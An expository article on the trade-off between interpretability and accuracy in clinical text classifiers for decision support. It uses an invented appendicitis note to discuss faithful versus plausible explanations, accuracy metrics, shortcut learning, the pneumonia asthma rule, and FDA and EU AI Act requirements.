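# Interpretability and accuracy in clinical text classifiers for decision support

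## What clinical text classifiers do and what counts as an explanation

A clinical text classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a piece of medical writing, such as an emergency note, a pathology report or the transcript of a therapy session. The label may be a diagnosis, a risk group or a code for the hospital's records. The software is a decision support system if the label reaches a clinician as a recommendation or a risk estimate and the clinician still makes the decision.

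The tasks differ greatly in the number of labels involved. In medical coding, a single note may need dozens of codes out of the thousands in the International Classification of Diseases, according to *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026). Predicting a risk usually means choosing between two labels. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care to predict whether the patient would die within 30 days. In mental health, the text is often conversation and the label is often somebody's opinion, so an "accurate" classifier is one that agrees with the people who supplied the labels. Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, reviewed 102 studies and found that the labels came from clinicians in 31 of them, from patients' own reports in 29 and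 from other raters in 26.

### One note, two routes

Take an invented emergency note:

> 24-year-old. Abdominal pain for 18 hours, began around the navel, now in the right lower abdomen. Vomiting. No appetite. Denies fever.

The question is whether a patient has appendicitis, and doctors get it wrong fairly often in both directions. In *Machine-learning based prediction of appendicitis for patients presenting with acute abdominal pain*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2024) cite figures showing that 9 to 10.5% of appendix operations are on patients who turn out not to have appendicitis, and that emergency departments miss 5.9 to 23.5% of adult cases.

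One way to get from the note to an answer is to use an end-to-end pretrained model. The model first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it by adjusting its internal numbers on labelled notes until its outputs match the labels. Given the example note, the model splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and recombines those lists through a stack of layers. It then condenses them into one list for the whole note and uses that list to compute a probability, say 0.83. None of these steps is labelled with a clinical finding such as "the pain has moved".

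The other route, a symptom pipeline, uses named findings. A first component fills in a form from the note (pain migration yes, appetite loss yes, fever no), and a second computes the probability from the form, without using the note. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, built a symptom pipeline for Dutch emergency reports. A language model small enough to run on a laptop extracts 16 signs and symptoms, which are entered with vital signs and intake data into an appendicitis model called HIVE.

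The wording of the form affects the answers. The researchers tell the language model to ignore vomiting when it answers the nausea question, so the example note would yield "no" for nausea. Under their instruction for fever, the answer is "no" both when the patient denies fever and when the note never mentions it, so the completed form does not distinguish the two cases.

### The clinician's vocabulary

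A domain-based explanation gives the grounds for a prediction in clinical units (symptoms, findings and criteria), each present or absent, which a clinician can check against the record. The surgeon Alfredo Alvarado published a list of such units for suspected appendicitis in *A practical score for the early diagnosis of acute appendicitis* (1986), based on the records of 305 patients. The score has eight items and a maximum of ten points. The weights below are those given in *Accuracy of the Raja Isteri Pengiran Anak Saleha Appendicitis (RIPASA) and Alvarado*, a later comparison of two appendicitis scores.

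| Alvarado item | Points | In the example note |
|---|---|---|
| Pain migrating to the right lower abdomen | 1 | Present |
| Loss of appetite | 1 | Present |
| Nausea or vomiting | 1 | Present |
| Tenderness in the right lower abdomen | 2 | Not recorded |
| Rebound tenderness (pain when the examiner's hand lets go) | 1 | Not recorded |
| Raised temperature | 1 | Fever denied, no measurement |
| Raised white cell count | 2 | Not recorded |
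| Shift towards young white cells | 1 | Not recorded |

The findings in the note add up to three points, and the missing items could add up to seven more. A total of 4 or less counts as low risk and 7 or more as high risk, so this patient could fall into either group after an abdominal examination and blood tests. A useful explanation therefore needs to mark each finding as present, absent or not recorded. In the 2024 data of Schipper and colleagues, doctors had recorded migration of pain to the right lower abdomen for 36% of patients with appendicitis and 5% of the others. They had noted its absence in about 1% of each group, and most of the remaining reports did not mention it.

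Highlighted words can express less. Attribution methods score each word for its contribution to the prediction, but a high score on "fever" does not show whether the model treated the fever as present or denied. No single word in the example note expresses the pain's migration, which is clear only from "began around the navel" and "now in the right lower abdomen" together. Mu and Chen argue more generally that clinical interpretability takes more than marking salient words.

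An explanation needs more than clinical vocabulary. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical AI, adds a test of clinical relevance, which requires the explanation to address what matters for the task at hand. Vomiting is on Alvarado's list, but in the Dutch data 56% of patients with appendicitis vomited, as did 51% of those without it. An explanation of the example note that rested on vomiting alone would be easy to check but would not help anyone make a decision.

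### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a 2026 review, found that researchers have not agreed on how "interpretability" differs from "explainability", and that many use the words interchangeably. It is more useful to distinguish models by where their explanations come from. The Alvarado score is interpretable by construction because it is a sum of points, and anyone who sees the points added up can see the whole calculation. To explain an end-to-end model's prediction, someone has to apply a second procedure afterward.

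Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to that second procedure on principle. If an explanation matched the original model on every input, it could replace the model. So the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly all the model's predictions may rely on different features.

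A symptom pipeline is not automatically interpretable. HIVE takes in named findings, but it combines them by adding up the outputs of 156 small decision trees, and its developers had to use an attribution method afterwards to learn which findings carried the most weight. A doctor can check every symptom that goes in but cannot practically follow the calculation by hand. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh one token against another. Researchers had taken these as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that.

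### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince a human reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose a hospital's surgical residents write "denies fever" because their template has that phrase, while everyone else writes "no fever". The residents mostly see patients already headed for surgery, so "denies" is correlated with appendicitis in the training notes. A classifier trained on those notes might give the example note a probability of 0.9 largely because of that word. This would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without any clinical connection to it. Mu and Chen list templates, section headers and repeated boilerplate among the usual sources of shortcuts.

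One explanation of that prediction cites the migrating pain, the missing appetite and the vomiting. Any surgeon would accept it, but it is unfaithful, because deleting all three findings from the note hardly changes the probability. Another explanation cites the word "denies". No surgeon would find it convincing, but it is faithful, and it is the one that would lead somebody to repair the model.

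Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would not reflect the model's reasoning.

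Recent evidence suggests that the gap is wide in practice. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts overall and 19.2% of the symptoms. These figures probably overstate the problem. If the example note contains three findings that each point to appendicitis, removing one may change nothing even though the model used all three. That would also help explain why correct answers scored worse than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), since easy questions tend to contain more clues than a model needs to answer them. The researchers present the test as a measure of how sensitive the answers are and make no claim about internal mechanisms.

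Every existing test of faithfulness is indirect, and different tests can give different results for the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, instead of whether it is faithful or not.

### Measuring accuracy

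Accuracy has several measures, and they can rank the same models differently. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate them with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It is not a text classifier, but the arithmetic is the same. Counting every patient with a probability of 10% or more as high risk gives this table for 894 women:

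| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) |
| Low risk | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of malignant tumours that the model puts in the high-risk group: 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of benign tumours that it puts in the low-risk group: 296 of 460, or 64%. Precision is the share of high-risk patients who do have cancer: 414 of 578, or 72%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

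F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

All four figures depend on the 10% threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Here there are 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and the AUC is 0.91. Because AUC depends only on ranking, dividing every probability by 100 would not change it. But every probability would then fall below the 10% threshold, and the model would recommend against major surgery even for women with obvious cancers.

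Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC together with a check on the predicted probabilities and a measure of clinical benefit. They advise against F1, which ignores true negatives and depends on which class is labeled positive. In the table above, F1 is 0.76 instead of 0.82 if "benign" is the positive label. Text classification researchers still report F1, partly because the percentage of correct answers is a worse measure when the outcome is rare. In Mu and Chen's data, about 1,830 of the 49,832 notes belong to patients who died within 30 days, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 96% of the time.

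### A trade-off that can be tested

Rudin rejects as a myth the widespread belief that a model must give up accuracy to become interpretable, and points out that a well-known chart of this trade-off has no units on its axes and no data behind it. The chart comes from a funding call by the US defence research agency DARPA. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A clinical note has to be converted into such data first. The argument therefore applies to the second half of a symptom pipeline, which makes predictions from extracted symptoms, but it does not settle whether the first half, which extracts them from the note, can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

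For clinical text, an experiment can test the assumption by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it must decide through clinical findings. The experimenter trains an end-to-end model and a findings-only model on the same notes and labels, then compares their AUC on the same unseen patients. A gap can arise because the findings-only model's first component records findings incorrectly, or because its list of findings omits something useful, such as the 18 hours in the example note, which the Alvarado score doesn't include. The end-to-end model may also do better because it relies on a shortcut like "denies". In that case, its lead should shrink under dataset transfer, when both models are tested on notes from another hospital.

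The 2026 appendicitis study isolates the first of these causes. Schipper and colleagues kept HIVE fixed and changed only who filled in the form for 68 test patients. AUC was 0.924 and 0.917 with forms from two emergency physicians, 0.911 with the language model's forms, and 0.871 when the language model had shorter instructions. Sixty-eight patients yield at most 1,156 pairs to rank, so the difference between 0.911 and 0.924 is about 15 pairs. Careful extraction seems to lower AUC only slightly here, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of information the form itself leaves out. That information could matter. In an older American study, *Prediction of acute appendicitis among patients with undifferentiated abdominal pain*, adding free text to the structured fields of emergency records raised the AUC for adults from 0.72 to 0.78.

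Few researchers worked on such questions while neural networks were becoming the dominant method in the field. *From admission to discharge* (Klug, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed medical papers from the main language-processing conferences and workshops between late 2018 and 2022. More than 70% relied on neural networks that are hard to interpret, and only 21 papers (4%) mentioned explainability or interpretability. Six of those 21 reported some evaluation of their explanations, three with the help of one or two clinicians. Most of the others simply asserted that their model was more interpretable.

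## Why decision support is said to need reasons in clinical terms

The argument for domain-based explanations runs roughly as follows:

1. The clinician answers for the decision, whatever the software recommended.
2. Even a very accurate model is wrong about some patients, so the clinician must decide case by case whether to follow it.
3. To do that on more than a hunch, the clinician has to compare the grounds of the prediction with what they know about the patient.
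4. That comparison is possible only if the grounds are findings someone can check, such as "the pain moved to the right lower abdomen".

Almost everyone accepts that clinicians are responsible and that models make mistakes, but people disagree about whether a clinician needs to know the reasons for a recommendation to judge it, or whether the model's record on earlier patients is enough.

In the emergency note from the previous section, the patient denies fever. Suppose the surgeon learns that the patient took paracetamol, which can hide a fever, an hour before arriving. The surgeon can easily adjust the Alvarado score, because the total can be at most one point too low. But if the surgeon has only a probability of 0.83, they cannot tell how much, if at all, the lack of fever lowered it.

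Rudin makes this a general objection to black boxes in high-stakes decisions, because the person deciding often knows something that is not in the database. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to factor in themselves, though many may not know this. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to find the mistake.

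Rudin argues that adding an explanation afterwards does not solve the problem, because it may leave out what the user most needs. Rudin shows an image classifier's highlights for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", on the same photograph of a dog. The highlights look almost identical, so they show which parts of the image the model used but give no reason to prefer either label. Rudin therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

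### The asthma rule

The standard example of an error found by reading a model comes from a mid-1990s US project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient features. A less accurate program, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

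Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their death rate. According to a later conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who recognised why it probably held in the data.

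The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they dropped them. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could remove it by changing a single weight.

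Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model of this form:

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and g is a fixed function that converts it to a risk score. Each fⱼ is a curve the model learns for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The final model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms, and a person can inspect all 56 one at a time. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

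The new model again linked asthma to lower risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, possibly for the same reason, and this worried the researchers too.

The asthma case is good evidence that testing on held-out patients can miss a dangerous error. The pattern held in the test patients as well as the training patients, so a model that used it would have scored better. The case is weaker evidence for explaining each prediction to the clinician, because the researchers found the problem by reading a whole model before anyone used it on patients, and the model's inputs were already clinical findings. A doctor who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside one patient's score might also have caught the error, but the researchers did not test that.

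### The case for putting accuracy first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) rejects the demand that a system, or the expert relying on it, show how its advice follows from a causal model of the domain and from the principles for acting on that model. His description of this demand draws on older research on expert systems. London argues that medicine often fails the same test, because doctors frequently do not know how a disease develops or why a treatment works, and they routinely make opaque decisions based on associations.

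Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, rigorous testing is often a better guide than an explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain harms patients by missing some illnesses and misdiagnosing others.

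Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 papers on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. They quote McCoy and colleagues, who point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants with good results while only partly understanding how they work.

These examples are a strong argument against requiring a causal mechanism, but a weaker one against requiring checkable findings. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works but does know that this patient is getting it because of a diagnosis based on recorded symptoms. The Alvarado score doesn't explain appendicitis either, but a surgeon can check every item on it.

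Another reply is that the results of drug trials apply to new patients better than the results of model tests do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development, but then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They answer that this problem comes from the model's quality and its training data. Clinicians can compare their own patients with the people in the training data without an explanation of individual predictions.

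A table of patient demographics seems adequate for age or ethnicity. It works less well for text, because a classifier can also depend on how people write. If a model has learned to associate "denies fever" with appendicitis, as in the invented example of the surgical residents' template, the table will not show it.

London also answers the asthma example, arguing that the model correctly learned the probability of death under normal care. With fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatic patients are in great danger without intensive care. This explanation of what went wrong is convincing, but somebody first had to notice that the treatment data mattered, and the researchers noticed because one of their models was readable.

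In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) grant that people want explanations for good reasons, including trust and transparency, but argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver these for decisions about individual patients. They describe several ways explanations fail, recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

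Ghassemi and colleagues largely agree with Rudin about after-the-fact explanations, but they would keep the black box and test it more rigorously, while Rudin would replace it with an interpretable model. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether an interpretable model of clinical text can be as accurate as a black box.

### Testing the ethical and legal arguments

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus in the 34 papers they reviewed and no trend over time. They examined each argument for explainability and concluded that none makes it necessary as long as a human makes the decision.

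A common argument is that patients cannot give informed consent to treatment if nobody can say how the software arrived at the diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already treat people with conditions of unknown cause, and they cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They also argue that a clinician who knows other things about the case can explain the treatment without the software's reasons, while a clinician who knows nothing else could not assess those reasons anyway. But this leaves out a clinician who knows a fair amount about the case and disagrees with the software, which is the situation that the argument for explanations is about.

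Some argue that justice requires explainable models because patients must be able to challenge decisions and opaque models can hide bias. Blackman and Veerapen point out that patients can still challenge the clinician's decision and that biased data will damage an explainable model too. An auditor can also measure whether a model makes more errors for one group than another without knowing how it works. That measurement doesn't explain the difference, however, and Rudin reasonably argues that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily in a model they can read.

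Trust is a weaker argument for explanations. Blackman and Veerapen think a clinician's trust should depend on how well the developers trained and tested the model, and they cite evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones. A persuasive explanation of a bad prediction would also increase trust, so more trust is not a benefit in itself.

The hardest argument to answer concerns liability. Some of the papers warn that a doctor who is sued after following or rejecting an unexplained recommendation would have no way to defend the choice. Blackman and Veerapen respond that the legal question is whether the clinician's decision process was reasonable given everything available, and that reasonable decisions sometimes turn out badly. They compare black boxes to clinical practice guidelines, which doctors use without following blindly, even though about half of the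 recommendations have only expert opinion behind them.

Comparing classifiers with clinical guidelines may do more to support the case for requiring reasons. A probability such as 0.83 comes with no conditions for its use, whereas a guideline normally states when its advice applies, so a doctor can check whether a patient meets those conditions even when the evidence is weak.

Reasons matter most when the surgeon and the model disagree. Suppose the surgeon puts the chance of appendicitis at 30% and the model puts it at 83%. If the model relied on findings the surgeon has already weighed, its estimate is a second opinion on the same evidence. If it picked up a line about the pain's migration that the surgeon overlooked, the surgeon should reconsider, and if it relied on the word "denies", the surgeon should ignore the estimate. The surgeon can't tell which of these happened from the 83% alone.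 Blackman and Veerapen say clinicians should consult the software rather than obey it. That is sensible, but consulting a colleague includes being able to ask for the reasons behind an opinion.

Blackman and Veerapen also give a mathematical reason to expect explainability to cost accuracy. Let F be the set of all possible models for a task, E the explainable ones among them, and A(m) the accuracy of model m. Since E is part of F,

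max A(m) over E ≤ max A(m) over F

The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but it can be equally accurate. This comparison also concerns the best models that exist, not the ones developers find with limited data and time. Rudin argues that developers who can read their models often end up with better ones because they spot mistakes in the data. Her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets. They found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while reading the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

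In their review, Blackman and Veerapen do accept the other camp's case against black boxes that make clinical decisions on their own. They find the arguments from justice and European fundamental rights convincing there, but complain that many authors treat every use of unexplained AI as if it made decisions this way.

### What the US and EU rules require

In the US, decision support software may be regulated as a medical device if clinicians cannot check the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals. It must also be intended to let those professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

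The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. The FDA counts symptoms and discharge summaries as medical information, so a classifier that reads notes can meet the input criteria fairly easily. Much then depends on whether the clinician can review the basis for the classifier's output.

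The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used. It also recommends that the output give relevant information about the individual patient, including gaps such as missing input values. The recommendation to report gaps is similar to the argument for marking findings as "not recorded".

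One of the agency's examples is close to a clinical text classifier. The software uses a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the decision is not urgent. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician cannot see which information it considers, judge whether the training data resemble their own patients, or understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

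The FDA treats software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, however clearly it explains its advice. The agency holds that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of time-critical advice, and that they over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are in a hurry. The rule covers software that warns of sepsis or stroke, and might cover an appendicitis model for emergency departments. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency has still not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. Another firm, Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about over-reliance.

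The US rules require less than they may seem to. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it is regulated as a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, interpret the new wording as calling for less detail than the 2022 version, because it refers to a summary of the general approach at a level that suits the user. The FDA does not require an interpretable model or set a test of faithfulness. A list of key variables that looks right to a doctor could therefore be accepted even if it has little to do with the model's calculation.

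The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses many of the same issues and imposes broader duties. It generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output.

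Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to a list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is less than an account of how the model reached its output.

Some ethicists have read the Act as requiring explainable medical AI, but its text does not specify a level of explainability or a method, or require explanations in clinical terms. The EU's older data protection law does not settle the question either. Blackman and Veerapen report the objection that its "right to explanation" of individual decisions appears only in a recital, which is not binding.

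Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The current consolidated text will show whether the dates have changed.

### What clinicians ask to know

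Clinicians want explanations, though often not for the reason given in the argument. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors behind each warning. It uses patient records and vital signs, not written notes.

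The researchers generated the factors with two attribution methods that sometimes disagreed. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. Most participants were not very concerned about this. Six indicated that accurate predictions mattered more to them than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously and examine the patient even if the explanation was poor.

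But every warning in the exercise was correct, so participants never needed an explanation to catch a mistake. None of them had used AI-driven decision support at work, so their answers are better evidence of what they expect to want than of what would protect their patients.

Their more specific requests fit the idea of a domain-based explanation quite well. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate, rather than routine figures like length of stay. Nine wanted context such as medical history and other illnesses, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. This is a preference for plausible explanations, and it does not guard against unfaithful ones.

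In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) found a similar preference when they surveyed 32 US clinicians, mostly nurses. The clinicians compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive care admission notes. Fifteen preferred written reasons, and 12 preferred words highlighted by LIME, a method that removes words and measures how the prediction changes. None preferred highlights based on attention weights, and 21 complained that those highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

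The written reasons came from a separate language model, which received the note and the predicted outcome and had to give the top three reasons for and against that outcome, without access to the predictive model's calculation. The explanation the clinicians liked best was therefore a fluent argument about the patient, and they could not tell whether the predictive model had used any of it.

Clinicians and developers also mean different things by "information". Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty when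 using these systems.

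## Why an end-to-end pretrained model gives no clinical reasons

A fine-tuned encoder, a common kind of clinical text classifier, outputs a score, such as the 0.83 the surgeon sees for the example note, without clinical reasons. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers instead of writing new text. Developers can print every number it computes, but none is defined as a clinical finding, so displaying them would not give the surgeon the missing reasons.

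### From the note to a probability

The model splits the note into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces, so "fever" might be one token and "navel" two. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, which in the widely used BioClinicalBERT is a list of 768 numbers. At this point, "fever" has the same vector whether it follows "denies" or "reports". The movement of the pain has no vector because no single word expresses it.

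Each layer then updates every token's vector with information from the others. The main operation is attention, which in simplified form is

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i, V is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and set how much each token j contributes. If "denies" has a large weight in the update of "fever", the new vector for "fever" can differ from the one it would have had after "reports". The vectors for "began", "navel", "now" and "abdomen" can also take in information from one another, and after several layers they may show that the pain moved. Whether they do depends on the training, and no step checks this.

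The model now has one vector per token and has to condense them into a single vector h, which is called pooling. Some developers use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, as Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, did for depression interviews. Others take the average of all T token vectors. A linear layer and a sigmoid function turn h into a probability:

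z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w and the constant b come from training. A probability of 0.83 corresponds to z = 1.59.

In this last step, w·h is a sum of 768 products. A list of them would show exactly how h became 0.83, but a surgeon cannot use the fact that coordinate 412 added 0.03. With average pooling, z also splits into one term per token, but the term for "fever" does not measure the contribution of that word alone, because by the last layer its vector also contains information about the pain and the vomiting.

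### Training on the label alone

Developers usually fine-tune such a model with cross-entropy loss. For one note with label y, which is 1 for appendicitis and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is 0.19 if the patient in the example has appendicitis and 1.77 if not. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all notes. The derivative of L with respect to z is p − y, here −0.17, and the example note affects the weights only through that number, which is the same whether the model arrived at 0.83 through the migrating pain or through the word "denies". The training data contain no list of the findings in the note, so the loss cannot penalise the model for missing one. Karthikeyan, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) fine-tuned models on intensive care admission notes with this loss. *ClinStructor*, their paper, also objects that developers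 who train on raw notes cannot tell exactly what information the model used.

A model may still learn to represent a finding if that improves its predictions, but sometimes the improvement is tiny. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a system that combines hospital data, note vectors and findings extracted from the notes. Merging affirmed and denied findings into a single "mentioned" flag hardly changed the AUC (0.638 to 0.636), although sensitivity fell from 67% to 61%. That system extracts findings explicitly, but the result suggests why an end-to-end model might learn negation poorly. If telling "fever" from "denies fever" barely improves the predictions, training does little to teach the model the difference.

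### No fixed place for a finding

Even a model that has learned about fever doesn't have to store that information in a single coordinate of h. The loss depends on h only through w·h, and rotating h and w together leaves w·h unchanged. Suppose h has two coordinates, and fever moves it by (1, 0) while migrating pain moves it by (0, 1). After a rotation of 45 degrees, fever moves it by (0.71, 0.71) and migrating pain by (−0.71, 0.71). Each coordinate now responds to both findings, but the predictions are the same, so minimizing cross-entropy doesn't favor the version that a person could read.

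This argument applies to the final vector, and the layers inside the model are a little easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, acknowledge that a concept need not line up with a single neuron. But they found that the neurons in one part of each layer describe a model's computation about as compactly as the features researchers extract with special-purpose tools. So "spread out over everything" is too strong. Someone still has to work out which neurons respond to a denied fever, because training does not label them.

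The example note fits into any encoder, but many discharge summaries are too long. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, cut theirs off after 1,024 tokens, and many BERT-type models accept only 512. A finding after the cutoff cannot affect the prediction, and the probability does not show that part of the note is missing.

Mu and Chen avoid truncating notes by dividing each one into overlapping chunks. They average the token vectors within each chunk, then combine the chunks with learned weights. This keeps the whole note, but attention does not cross between chunks. If the first chunk says that the pain began around the navel and the fourth says that it is now in the right lower abdomen, the model combines these two halves of the finding only after averaging each with the rest of its chunk.

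### Shortcuts

A model trained only on labels will use whatever predicts them, and the easiest clue in a note may be something a clinician has already decided. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT to predict which spine surgery patients would go home the next day. They had 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the day after surgery, and for those 438 they used only notes from the day of the operation. An attribution method still ranked "discharge", "dc" and references to the coming day among the strongest contributors to the model's predictions. A line such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" is the surgeon's own forecast of the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

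Filtering notes by date does not solve this, because doctors write down what they expect to do before they formally do it, as *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out. An appendicitis classifier would have the same problem with a note containing "theatre booked for 6 pm". Note length could also be a shortcut if doctors write more about sicker patients.

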